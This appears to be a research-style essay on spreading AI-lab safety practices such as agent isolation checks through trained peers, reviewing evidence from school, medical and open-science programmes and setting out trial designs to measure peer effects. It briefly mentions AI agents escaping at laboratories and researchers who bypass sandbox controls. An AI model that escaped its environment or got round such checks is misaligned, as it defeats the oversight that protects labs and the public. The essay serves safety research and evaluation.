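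As in these schools, members of an AI laboratory see each other daily and know whom they admire. But an isolation check is harder for peers to notice than a fight in a school corridor, because it happens in a configuration file on one person's screen. A trained researcher could post the result where the team discusses experiments, as the pupils signed their posters, or publicly thank a colleague who reported a near-miss.

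### Conversations about smoking

The British program ASSIST (A Stop Smoking in Schools Trial) relied on private conversations instead of posters, asking influential pupils to encourage their friends not to smoke whenever the subject came up. *Implementation of a peer-led school based smoking prevention programme* explains that pupils aged 12 and 13 named the most influential people in their year, and organizers invited the 18% with the most nominations. These pupils received two days of training away from school and four follow-up sessions over ten weeks, according to *Lessons from a peer-led obesity prevention programme in English schools*.

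Starkey, Moore and colleagues (2005) explain in *Rationale, design and conduct of a comprehensive evaluation* that no school program had yet proved effective at preventing smoking. The trial covered 10,730 pupils in 59 schools in England and Wales, and the researchers randomly assigned 30 of the schools to the program. Contemporary Pediatrics reports a 22% lower likelihood of smoking, though strictly the reduction is in the odds, the number of smokers divided by the number of non-smokers. Rona Campbell and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported a combined odds ratio of 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.96) in *The Lancet* in 2008.

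The effect seemed to fade. The odds of smoking were 23% lower after one year and 15% lower after two, by which time chance could explain the difference. The University of Bristol's *Stopping smoking in schools* quotes the psychologist Robin Mermelstein, who thought this might be a reason to choose and train new peer supporters every year.

A later study, *Exploring the mechanistic pathways of how social network influences social norms* (Montes, Blanco and colleagues, 2023), compared ASSIST with a course that teachers taught in class. It followed pupils at 12 schools in Northern Ireland and Colombia. The share of pupils who thought that others neither smoked nor approved of smoking rose from 82% to 85% in the ASSIST schools and fell from 91% to 89% in the others.

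Montes and colleagues conclude that ASSIST changed norms more. That may be right, but the ASSIST schools had more room to improve, since twice as many of their pupils began with a norm that favored smoking. The overall change was also tiny, with 55 pupils across all the schools moving toward norms against smoking and 48 moving away from them.

ASSIST is encouraging for laboratories because two days of training and some ordinary conversation apparently reduced smoking among pupils. However, most pupils that age don't smoke, so the trained pupils were defending an existing norm. A trained AI researcher may have to persuade colleagues to start doing something that few of them do and that takes time they would rather spend on results.

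Age is another difference. *Prosocial Influence and Opportunistic Conformity in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Chierchia, Pi-Sunyer and Blakemore) describes social influence as heightened during adolescence. Adults with doctorates may be harder to influence, although they too care what colleagues think of their work.

### Opinion leaders in medicine

Hospital staff are a closer comparison because they are highly trained adults with established habits. In many trials, researchers have asked doctors or nurses which colleagues they turn to for advice, then recruited those "opinion leaders" to promote a practice backed by good evidence. A Cochrane review by Gerd Flodgren and colleagues (2019) included 24 randomized trials. In the typical trial, the share of cases in which staff followed the recommended practice was 10.8 percentage points higher with opinion leaders than without them. The middle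 half of the results ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points.

If the same held in a laboratory where half of all experiments got a proper isolation check, opinion leaders would raise the share to about 61%. That would be a worthwhile gain from training a few people, but 39% of experiments would still lack a proper check. It was also unclear from the review whether patients were healthier as a result, and most of the trials did not clearly describe what the opinion leaders did. A laboratory copying them would have to guess how much time its trained researchers should spend and whether they should hold meetings or just talk to people.

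Opinion leaders in medicine promote practices that have usually been tested on patients, so a doctor who doubts a colleague's advice can read the trials. AI safety advice is newer, and researchers have little evidence to check it against, so a respected researcher could spread a mistake as easily as a trainer in a cascade could. It would be sensible to start with precautions whose value is obvious, such as testing whether a sealed environment is really sealed.

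### How large a minority has to be

In a 2018 paper in *Science*, Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested how many people it takes to overturn an established convention. They put 194 participants into ten online groups. In each round, they showed pairs of participants a picture of a face and asked them to name it. Players earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't, so each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people secretly working for them who always used a different name.

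When these people made up less than about a quarter of the group, the old name survived. At about a quarter or more, most of the others switched. The researchers' model had predicted a threshold near 25% for this game, but they expected the threshold to vary with the situation. For example, people who take more of their past rounds into account are slower to change.

The 25% figure may not hold in laboratories. Players had no reason to prefer one name over the other beyond wanting to match, whereas an isolation check takes extra work even when everyone does it. The players were anonymous and had equal status, so no supervisor could settle the matter. The planted minority also never gave in, but trained researchers have deadlines, and one who skips the check before a conference shows her colleagues that it is optional.

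The experiment applies better to practices that require people to do the same thing as their colleagues. For example, a team that shares code needs one format for recording which connections it tested, and people will use whichever format they expect the others to use. A persistent minority might well change that format without persuading anybody that the new one is better.

The figure still helps show how thinly a scheme spreads its seeds. Ten seeds are only 10% of a laboratory of 100 people, but they could make up a quarter of the members of four ten-person teams. The New Jersey program seeded only about 6% of each school, so if its effect is real, seeds can have some influence well below a quarter. But the New Jersey seeds were trying to reduce conflict, which can fall gradually, while players of the naming game had to choose one name or the other.

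### Whether researchers follow their supervisors

The best evidence from science itself concerns open science, which includes sharing data and making papers free to read. *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices* (Haven, Abunijela and colleagues, 2023) compared the publications of 211 doctoral candidates at four Dutch medical centers with those of their supervisors. The comparison left out supervisors' papers that the candidate had co-written, so the same paper could not count for both.

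Candidates whose supervisors had shared data had 4.6 times the odds of sharing their own (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 11.35). For example, if 3% of papers by other candidates came with open data, about 12% of papers by these candidates would. The estimate is very uncertain because open data was rare. Haven and colleagues could verify it for only 34 of the candidates' papers.

The result for open access was weaker. Candidates had about twice the odds of publishing open access if their supervisors did so more often than the national average, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers controlled for institution. Dutch universities have agreements with publishers that make open access easy, and 83% of the papers in the sample were already open. A supervisor's example may matter less when the institution has already made a practice the default.

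Haven and colleagues do not claim that supervisors caused the difference. A supervisor and her student usually work in the same specialty, and geneticists, for example, may share data more readily than researchers who study patients. Supervisors also often co-write their students' papers, so a supervisor may have decided to share the data herself. Students can also influence their supervisors, since doctoral candidates lead many of the local groups that promote open science. Separating influence from shared circumstances needs a different study design.

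Even so, the study used published papers, while most earlier research on supervision had asked people how they behave. A laboratory could similarly use its experiment logs to check whether new researchers test their environments more often when their supervisors do.

What mentors talk about may also matter. Melissa Anderson and colleagues (2007) surveyed 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Early-career scientists whose mentors had discussed research ethics with them were less likely to report some kinds of misbehavior of their own. Those whose mentors had taught them how to survive in the profession were more likely to report some kinds. Perhaps those mentors passed on a willingness to cut corners, but scientists under heavy pressure may also seek more advice on survival. About half of those invited did not reply, and people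 who had misbehaved may have been the least willing to do so.

Trained people may pass on more than what the course taught them. A mentor may recommend isolation checks one day and explain how to beat a rival group to publication a few days later, leaving her student to work out which advice she really means.

*Developing an open science 'mindset'* (Hagger, 2021) suggests that research groups tend to take up open science if they have a strong advocate among their members. It is an opinion essay and adds little to the evidence, but it points to an easy first step for organizers, who could look for groups that already have one advocate and train a second person there.

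### What researchers believe about their colleagues

People often have to guess why their colleagues follow a practice. In *Beliefs about social dynamics and open science*, Thomas, Bourg and Saxe (2025) asked researchers at an American university why they shared their papers and materials, and why others did. Respondents said they wanted to help other scientists and the public, but thought their colleagues were motivated more by requirements or prestige.

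Surveys on open science usually attract its supporters, so Thomas and colleagues visited 26 laboratory meetings and asked everyone present to take part. Of the 315 people there, 299 did. Support for open science was very high even in this group, and people's own motives again differed from those they attributed to others.

They could not all be right that they were more public-spirited than their colleagues. Some may have overrated themselves, and others may have judged their colleagues too harshly. Either way, a researcher who thinks her colleagues test their environments only because a manager insists will expect them to stop when the manager leaves, and won't expect them to object if she skips a test herself.

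Thomas and colleagues suggest telling researchers how widely their colleagues support open science, but they did not test this. They asked about motives and plans and did not observe what anyone did. Their findings also don't show whether researchers misjudge how often their colleagues share.

A laboratory could try the suggestion by surveying what its staff want and publishing the results. It should be more careful about publishing what they do. If 90% of experiments get an isolation check, publishing that figure may persuade the remaining researchers to join in. If only 10% do, everyone will see that skipping the check is normal. In that case, the laboratory might do better to report that most staff want the check, if that is true, and wait until the practice is more common before publishing how often it happens.

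### Choosing ten seeds in a laboratory of 100

Suppose a laboratory with 100 researchers can train ten of them. It could pick the ten most senior, accept the first ten volunteers, or ask everyone to name the five colleagues they most often go to for help with experiments, then train the ten named most often. In that survey, each researcher would be named five times on average.

The table uses invented averages for each group of ten. The volunteers get about the average number of nominations, the senior people get somewhat more, and the most-nominated people get four times the average.

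| How the laboratory chooses | Nominations per seed | Share of all nominations | Researchers who named at least one seed | Researchers who named at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering | 5 | 10% | 41% | 8% |
| Seniority | 8 | 16% | 58% | 18% |
| Peer nomination | 20 | 40% | 92% | 66% |

The last two columns treat each of a researcher's five choices as an independent draw. Under seniority, each choice has a 16% chance of being a seed, so the chance that none of the five is a seed is 0.84⁵, or about 42%. The chance of exactly one seed is 5 × 0.16 × 0.84⁴, or about 40%, which leaves about 18% for two or more.

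Choosing trainees by peer nomination works about twice as well as taking volunteers for spreading news, and about eight times as well for spreading a practice that people adopt only after seeing two examples. These ratios won't hold exactly in real laboratories, because people who name one member of a team tend to name others in it, but the advantage of training well-connected people should still be larger when their peers need more than one example.

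Nominated people may decline. If only six of the ten took the course, their share of nominations would fall to 24% and about 35% of researchers would have named two seeds. That is still nearly twice the figure for senior staff who all attended. But busy people who are pressed to attend could resent the course and say so, which would be worse than having fewer seeds.

Popular colleagues may also have bad habits. According to Princeton University, some of the best-connected pupils were in the middle of their schools' conflicts, and adults would not usually have chosen them as leaders. In a laboratory, the person everyone asks for help may be the one who knows how to bypass the controls to get an experiment running. Training her is risky, since colleagues will notice if she carries on as before. But hers could also be the most valuable place on the course, because her colleagues already copy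 her shortcuts.

Senior people can give others time for the check and change shared tools, which nominations do not measure. Training a mixture of much-nominated and senior people would probably work best. If the laboratory trained eight much-nominated people and two senior ones, with the averages in the table, about 58% of researchers would have named at least two seeds. This is somewhat less reach than training only much-nominated people would give, but the group would include two people who can approve a delay.

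The wording of the question also affects who is identified. Paluck and colleagues asked pupils whom they had chosen to spend time with, whereas the ASSIST organizers asked who was influential. In a laboratory, asking "Who helped you set up your last experiment?" is more likely to identify people whose technical habits others copy than asking about friendship, which may identify the most sociable people instead.

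A complete survey isn't always practical. *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change* describes a simpler method, used by researchers in Honduran villages, of picking people at random and then training their friends. People with many contacts appear on more lists of friends, so this method tends to find better-connected people than random selection. A laboratory could ask 20 randomly chosen researchers for one name each and begin by training anyone named more than once.

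Whichever method it uses, the laboratory should keep the nominations away from managers who decide on promotions. People would answer differently if a colleague's job depended on the result. In New Jersey, only the researchers knew which seeds were expected to be most influential.

The seeds will also need support after the course. *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia* describes a version of the New Jersey program in which a trained assistant met the pupils every week to help them identify common conflicts at their school. An AI laboratory's seeds could meet regularly to discuss which precautions colleagues are skipping, and why. If colleagues skip a check because it takes two hours, the seeds would do better to shorten it than to keep recommending it.

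### What can stop a practice from spreading

Junior researchers can set an example, but they often can't object. A doctoral candidate who sees her supervisor start an agent without testing its connections may say nothing, and if she speaks, he can ignore her. Haven and colleagues say good supervision includes an atmosphere where candidates can admit mistakes and question how things are done. A course for juniors cannot create that atmosphere by itself. The head of the laboratory could help by announcing that anyone may pause a run until somebody shows the result of the isolation check. A junior researcher could then apply a rule her supervisor had already accepted, which is much easier than accusing him of carelessness.

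Staff turnover removes seeds just as others are beginning to copy them. If a quarter of a laboratory's researchers leave each year, a team with two seeds has a 56% chance of still having both after one year and a 32% chance after two. A team with three seeds has an 84% chance of still having at least two after one year and a 59% chance after two. A third seed may be unnecessary when the course ends, but she provides some insurance against later departures. Choosing new seeds every year, as Mermelstein suggested for ASSIST, would also bring in people newcomers know.

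A trained researcher who moves to another laboratory will often be the only trained person there. Her own habits may last, as those of the biology teachers in FIRST IV did, but if her new colleagues need to see two people follow a practice before they adopt it, they won't copy her. Organizers could put her in touch with the nearest graduates of the course or offer one of her new colleagues a place on it.

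Publication races are harder to deal with, because a group that delays its paper by a month to take precautions may lose credit to a rival that takes none. Earlier surveys cited by Thomas and colleagues found that researchers commonly give the wish to publish first as a reason for not sharing data. Their own study found no sign that people who saw their field as competitive were less willing to share, but it asked about plans, which are harder to keep when a rival is about to publish. Researchers in a race are most likely to keep taking precautions that need only minutes. For slower precautions, colleagues' influence may not be enough unless conferences require them of every group.

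Trained people may also cluster. Volunteers for a safety course are likely to come from the safety team, where colleagues already take most of the precautions, and they may go on talking mainly to each other. If ten seeds were in one team of 12, only the other two members would see their example. Since people may need to see a practice more than once, an organizer could place two or three seeds in each team that runs hazardous experiments, rather than one in every team, starting with teams that often share code or review each other's work. If the practice takes hold in two of these teams, researchers in a third team that works with both will see several colleagues follow it.

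## Measuring whether a scheme changed the field

Suppose an organizer compares 20 AI laboratories two years after a safety course began. In the ten that sent people on it, 40% of papers with potential for misuse report a concrete countermeasure, compared with 20% in the ten that sent nobody. This difference could exist even if the course had changed nothing, so it doesn't establish that the course worked or that its graduates influenced their colleagues.

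### Three explanations for one difference

Selection means the groups differed from the start. Careful people volunteer for safety courses, careful laboratories pay for them, and careful researchers like to work together. Shared environment means something else, such as a conference rule or new software, changed the practice of people who work together. Influence means researchers changed their practice because their trained colleagues did. The table shows how each could produce the organizer's figures.

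| Explanation | Sent people: before | Sent people: after | Sent nobody: before | Sent nobody: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Shared environment | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Influence | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

With records from before the course, an evaluator could detect selection in this example but couldn't distinguish shared environment from influence. The laboratories that sent people might publish mostly at the security conferences that tightened their ethics rules for 2026, or they might have just hired careful new directors who changed the laboratories' rules and sent staff on the course in the same month.

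Anyone who compares only the trained laboratories before and after a course may credit it with changes caused by a rule that applies to every laboratory. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist on ethics and reproducibility, according to the copy printed in *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026). If a course began in the same year as such a rule, papers from untrained laboratories would change too.

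In a Danish trial that Nexø and colleagues reviewed, trained coworkers taught hospital nurses safer ways to move patients. These nurses' test scores rose by 1.61 points over a year, but scores also rose by 1.11 points among nurses who followed their usual routine. Measuring only the first group before and after would have made the training appear responsible for the full 1.61 points, about three times the difference between the groups.

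Statisticians can try to correct for such differences with data about each person. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why this usually fails. They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both enjoy thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case, but an observer sees two friends jump in all three.

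Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong assumptions, observation alone cannot separate influence from selection when an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do. One study they discuss accounted for 46 characteristics of people who used an instant messaging service, but could still have missed a relevant one. Among AI researchers, the missing trait might be conscientiousness, which few laboratories record.

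One-sided relationships don't prove influence either. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with no influence and still found the lopsided pattern in behavior that one would expect if, for example, a researcher often asked a colleague for help, he never asked her, and influence ran only from him to her. A laboratory that surveys its staff to choose whom to train first therefore can't use the same survey to prove that anyone followed them.

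*Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches* (Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, 2008) applied standard methods for detecting peer effects to traits that teenagers can hardly catch from friends. A friend's acne appeared to raise a teenager's odds of acne by 62%, and a friend's headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by 47%, though chance could explain both results. Height also seemed to spread, and that result was statistically significant. After adjustment for the friends' shared surroundings, all three effects shrank and none was statistically significant.

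### Randomizing whole laboratories

Choosing which laboratories get the course by lottery avoids selection bias. A new law or conference rule then affects the trained and untrained laboratories about equally. The organizer can offer the course to the untrained laboratories once the trial ends.

Comparing laboratories that received the course with those still waiting for it measures the effect on a laboratory as a whole, which may come entirely from the people who took the course. To measure whether the training spreads to peers, the organizer has to compare the trainees' colleagues separately. She should choose the trainees in every laboratory before the lottery and exclude them from both groups. Otherwise she would compare only the untrained colleagues in one group with everyone in the other, including its keenest members.

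There are too few frontier laboratories for this design. Suppose six agree to take part and three are chosen at random to get the course, which can happen in 20 ways. If the course had no effect, those three would still rank as the best three one time in 20, and as either the best or the worst three one time in ten. Even if the trained laboratories ranked highest, the result would therefore not be significant at the usual 5% level in a test that allows for harm as well as benefit.

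An organizer could instead randomize teams inside one large laboratory, but those teams share code and managers and eat lunch together, so the training could reach the comparison teams. University groups are more numerous and more separate. A trial among them would show whether the training can spread between researchers, but not whether it would spread in a company about to release a product.

### Varying how many people are trained

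A two-stage trial separates the effect of training on trainees from its effect on their colleagues. The organizer randomly chooses what share of each team to train, then randomly chooses who in each team takes the course. To measure the effect on colleagues, the organizer can compare untrained people in teams where many took the course with untrained people in teams where few or none did.

*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) illustrates the method with a trial of public health insurance in India. Researchers randomly divided 436 villages into three groups and offered insurance to 90%, 70% or 50% of the participating households in each village. This let them test whether a household's use of hospitals depended on how many of its neighbors had received the offer. Every village included some households that received the offer,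 so the trial could not show how households behaved when none of their neighbors had received it. A trial of training for AI researchers should therefore include some teams in which nobody is trained.

These invented results show the percentage of experiments that get an isolation check.

| Share of team trained | Trained members | Untrained members |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| One-third | 80% | 55% |
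| Two-thirds | 85% | 70% |

The spillover, or effect on untrained colleagues, is 5 percentage points when a third of the team is trained and 20 points when two-thirds are. An evaluator who compared only trained and untrained members of the same team would find a gap of 25 points in the teams with fewer trained members and 15 in the teams with more, and would wrongly conclude that the course worked worse where it had helped most.

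Spillovers can also be negative. If untrained researchers assume that a trained colleague will test the environment, they may test it less often themselves. A study that measured only a team's total testing could miss this decline, because the trained members' gains would offset it.

Researchers have used two-stage trials to detect spillovers, including those of a large program to improve school attendance, according to *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016). A simpler lottery can sometimes detect spillovers too. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) includes a proof that researchers can identify spillovers whenever every possible combination of trained and untrained people has some chance of occurring. A course with too many applicants could choose trainees at random, which would place two in some teams and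 none in others. But few teams might end up with two, so the estimate could be very imprecise.

Jiang and colleagues assume that people are affected only by others in their own cluster, here their team. But AI researchers copy code from other laboratories, read each other's papers and change employers. If good practice spreads to the comparison teams and improves their work too, the trial underestimates the effect. Jiang and colleagues also assume that only the number of trained colleagues matters, not who they are. The New Jersey school trial suggests that well-connected people have more influence. Without this assumption, the estimated averages would still be right, but the usual margins of error might not be.

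The organizer must also decide who counts as a peer. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (2026) summarizes a study of French economists by Bosquet and colleagues, who used a national contest that assigns new professors to universities. The lowest-ranked successful candidates had little choice of where to go, so the field of the professor a university received was close to random. Bosquet and colleagues found no peer effects when they counted everyone at a university as peers, but they did find effects when they allowed for differences in how people interact. These effects were weaker for women and older researchers. A certification trial that counted everyone at a large AI company as a peer could similarly miss a real effect among people who share experiments.

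### Staggering the start

In a staggered rollout, which medical researchers call a stepped wedge trial, every laboratory eventually gets the course, in random order. Each laboratory provides results from before and after it starts the course. This design appeals to organizers who can train only a few laboratories at a time, and to laboratories that would refuse to join a trial that might never give them the course.

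The main weakness of a stepped wedge trial is that a general improvement over time can look like an effect of the course. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains that most of the untrained observations come from early in the trial and most of the trained ones from late in it. A review cited in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* found that 67% of published stepped wedge trials had failed to adjust for such trends. This mistake would be especially serious in AI. A trial that ran through the summer of 2026 would have covered several months in which laboratories were rewriting their test procedures after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

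*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes "vertical" comparisons, between trained and waiting groups in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, between the same group's earlier and later results. Only vertical comparisons keep the benefit of assigning start dates by lottery. If six frontier laboratories started one after another, each vertical comparison would involve six laboratories at most.

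Organizers may want to let the keenest laboratories go first, but that would bring back selection bias. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015) argue in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* that randomizing the order prevents this bias and makes the process transparent. Laboratories waiting their turn may also start early, perhaps by borrowing the course materials. Rennert, Heo and colleagues (2021) treat this as a problem to plan for in *Accounting for confounding by time, early intervention adoption, and time-varying effect modification*. Organizers should record who has seen the materials, since they are unlikely to be able to stop laboratories from sharing them.

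### Applicants who just missed a place

Existing AI safety courses could make an easier comparison using records they already have. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programs that prepare people for careers in the field, found that none had published results for any comparison group. Most score applicants numerically and reject a large majority of them. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, so a difference in what they do later is fairly good evidence of the program's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

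The auditor proposes comparing the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed. An organizer could extend this to peers by comparing the two groups' colleagues. The programs are small (12 to 60 places in the auditor's examples), so several would have to pool their data. They would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores.

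Some readers suggested going further and randomizing admission among the best applicants. A commenter from MATS, one of the largest programs, objected that AI is advancing too fast to accept even slightly weaker fellows for the sake of a study. That objection holds if the program can tell which applicants are better. Near the cutoff it probably can't, so a lottery there would do little to weaken the cohort.

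### What to measure

The trial will be wasted if it measures its outcome by surveying the participants. Checklists have much the same weakness. They verify "intention, not execution", according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), and an author who invented her results could fill one out as easily as an honest author. NeurIPS does not generally reject authors for answering "no", which removes one reason to lie, but its checklist still records only what authors report.

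Coders can read papers and count those with concrete countermeasures, as Happe and Cito did in their audit of 54 papers on hacking agents. Happe did the first round of coding himself, and one of the papers was his own. A trial needs two outside coders who don't know which laboratory wrote a paper or whether that laboratory took the course. Someone should remove names, acknowledgments and any mention of the course before the coders see the papers.

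Authors can satisfy the coders by adding a paragraph, which a language model can draft. An evaluator should therefore check a sample of the claims, for instance by requesting access to a tool that is supposedly restricted. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) shows that checking more than a paper's text is becoming practical. Dong, Zhang and Zheng used an AI agent to test whether the code behind 36 conference papers reproduced 133 tables and figures, and raised 20 issues after human review. Their system tested reproducibility, so someone would have to adapt it for safety.

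The mix of papers can also distort the results. In the audit, preprints discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often as papers from the indexed literature, although that difference could be chance. A laboratory that began posting more preprints might seem to improve without changing its practice. Only one of the 54 papers had found a new vulnerability in ordinary software, so most authors could not have earned credit for disclosing one.

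Experiment logs measure daily work more directly. An evaluator could count the share of agent runs in which somebody tested the agent's isolation before starting. But a script can write "isolation verified" without testing anything, so the evaluator should look for the output of the test itself. A team can also raise its share by splitting its work into many trivial runs that are easy to check, so the evaluator should count hazardous experiments separately. If a laboratory automates the check for everyone, its logs will show a perfect score whether or not researchers' norms have changed.

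Incident reports are the easiest outcome to misread, because training should reduce incidents but increase the share that people report. Suppose staff report 20 incidents in a year. An independent search of the logs finds 30, of which staff had reported 12, or 40%. If staff reported 40% of all incidents, there were about 50 in total. The next year, after the course, staff report 30. The search finds 20, of which they had reported 15, or 75%, which implies a total of about 40. Reports therefore rose by half even though the estimated number of incidents fell by a fifth.

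This method assumes that the search and the staff find incidents independently. Both tend to find the conspicuous ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Managers can also discourage reports to make a laboratory look safe, or encourage trivial ones to make it look honest. A more direct test is to plant a harmless fault, such as an open connection to a dummy server, and see whether anyone reports it.

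The evaluator could also count releases that changed after a safety review, by comparing the first plan with what the laboratory published. A researcher could inflate this count by proposing something reckless and then retreating to the version she wanted all along. The count could also fall because people have learned to plan carefully, which leaves reviewers less to change. Outside experts should therefore rate the first plan and the final release separately, without knowing which is which.

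With so many outcomes, one will probably improve by chance, so the organizer should publish her main outcome and analysis plan before the trial starts. Machine learning conferences do not require this, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) points out.

### How many papers a trial needs

Suppose a trial is meant to detect a rise from 15% to 25% in the share of papers with concrete countermeasures. The 15% comes from the audit of hacking agents. The organizer accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size if it is real. The number of papers needed in each arm, meaning the trained group or the comparison group, is:

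(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 247

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the study is meant to detect.

This calculation treats every paper as independent, but papers from one laboratory resemble each other because their authors share supervisors, software and habits. If each laboratory contributes five papers and the correlation between them is 0.1, the required number of papers must be multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4. The result is about 346 papers, or 70 laboratories, per arm.

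Collecting more papers from each laboratory helps only up to a point. With 50 papers each, the trial would still need 30 laboratories per arm, and no number of papers would bring that below 25. The trial therefore needs at least 50 laboratories in total, far more than train frontier models. With five papers from each laboratory, it would also need about 700 papers, but Happe and Cito found only 54 on hacking agents in about three and a half years, so the organizer would have to include other hazardous topics, for which nobody knows the starting rate.

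An effect on untrained colleagues is harder to detect than an effect on the laboratory as a whole. If two of a laboratory's five papers have a trained author, only the other three count. The effect on colleagues is also likely to be smaller, and detecting an effect half as large takes nearly four times as many papers.

| What the trial counts | Papers per laboratory | Rise to detect | Laboratories per arm |
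|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 5 | 15% to 25% | 70 |
| Papers by untrained colleagues | 3 | 15% to 25% | 99 |
| Papers by untrained colleagues | 3 | 15% to 20% | About 360 |

Few organizers could recruit 720 laboratories. Logs would be a better main outcome for measuring peer spread, because isolation checks happen far more often than papers and a course might change them by more than five percentage points. Data on each team from before the trial would further reduce the number of teams needed. A first trial might use logs from about 100 university teams and treat papers as a secondary outcome.

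The table shows how to interpret results that an organizer might get.

| Result | Counts for or against peer spread? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories that chose the course have better papers | Neither | They may have been more careful already |
| Practice improves everywhere after a new conference rule | Neither | The rule may explain it |
| Graduates say their colleagues have changed | Neither | Nobody observed the colleagues |
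| Incident reports rise | Neither | There may be more incidents or better reporting |
| A trial with six laboratories finds no significant difference | Neither | It could easily miss a large effect |
| After a lottery, trained people improve and a large trial rules out a useful gain among colleagues | Against | The course works only for those who take it |
| After a lottery, untrained people check less often when more colleagues are trained | Against | They may be leaving the checks to others |
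| After a lottery, logs show untrained people checking more often than similar people in comparison teams | For | Chance decided which teams had trained members |
| The same gain grows with the share of the team trained and lasts after the trained members leave | Strongly for | The rest of the team keeps up the practice without them |
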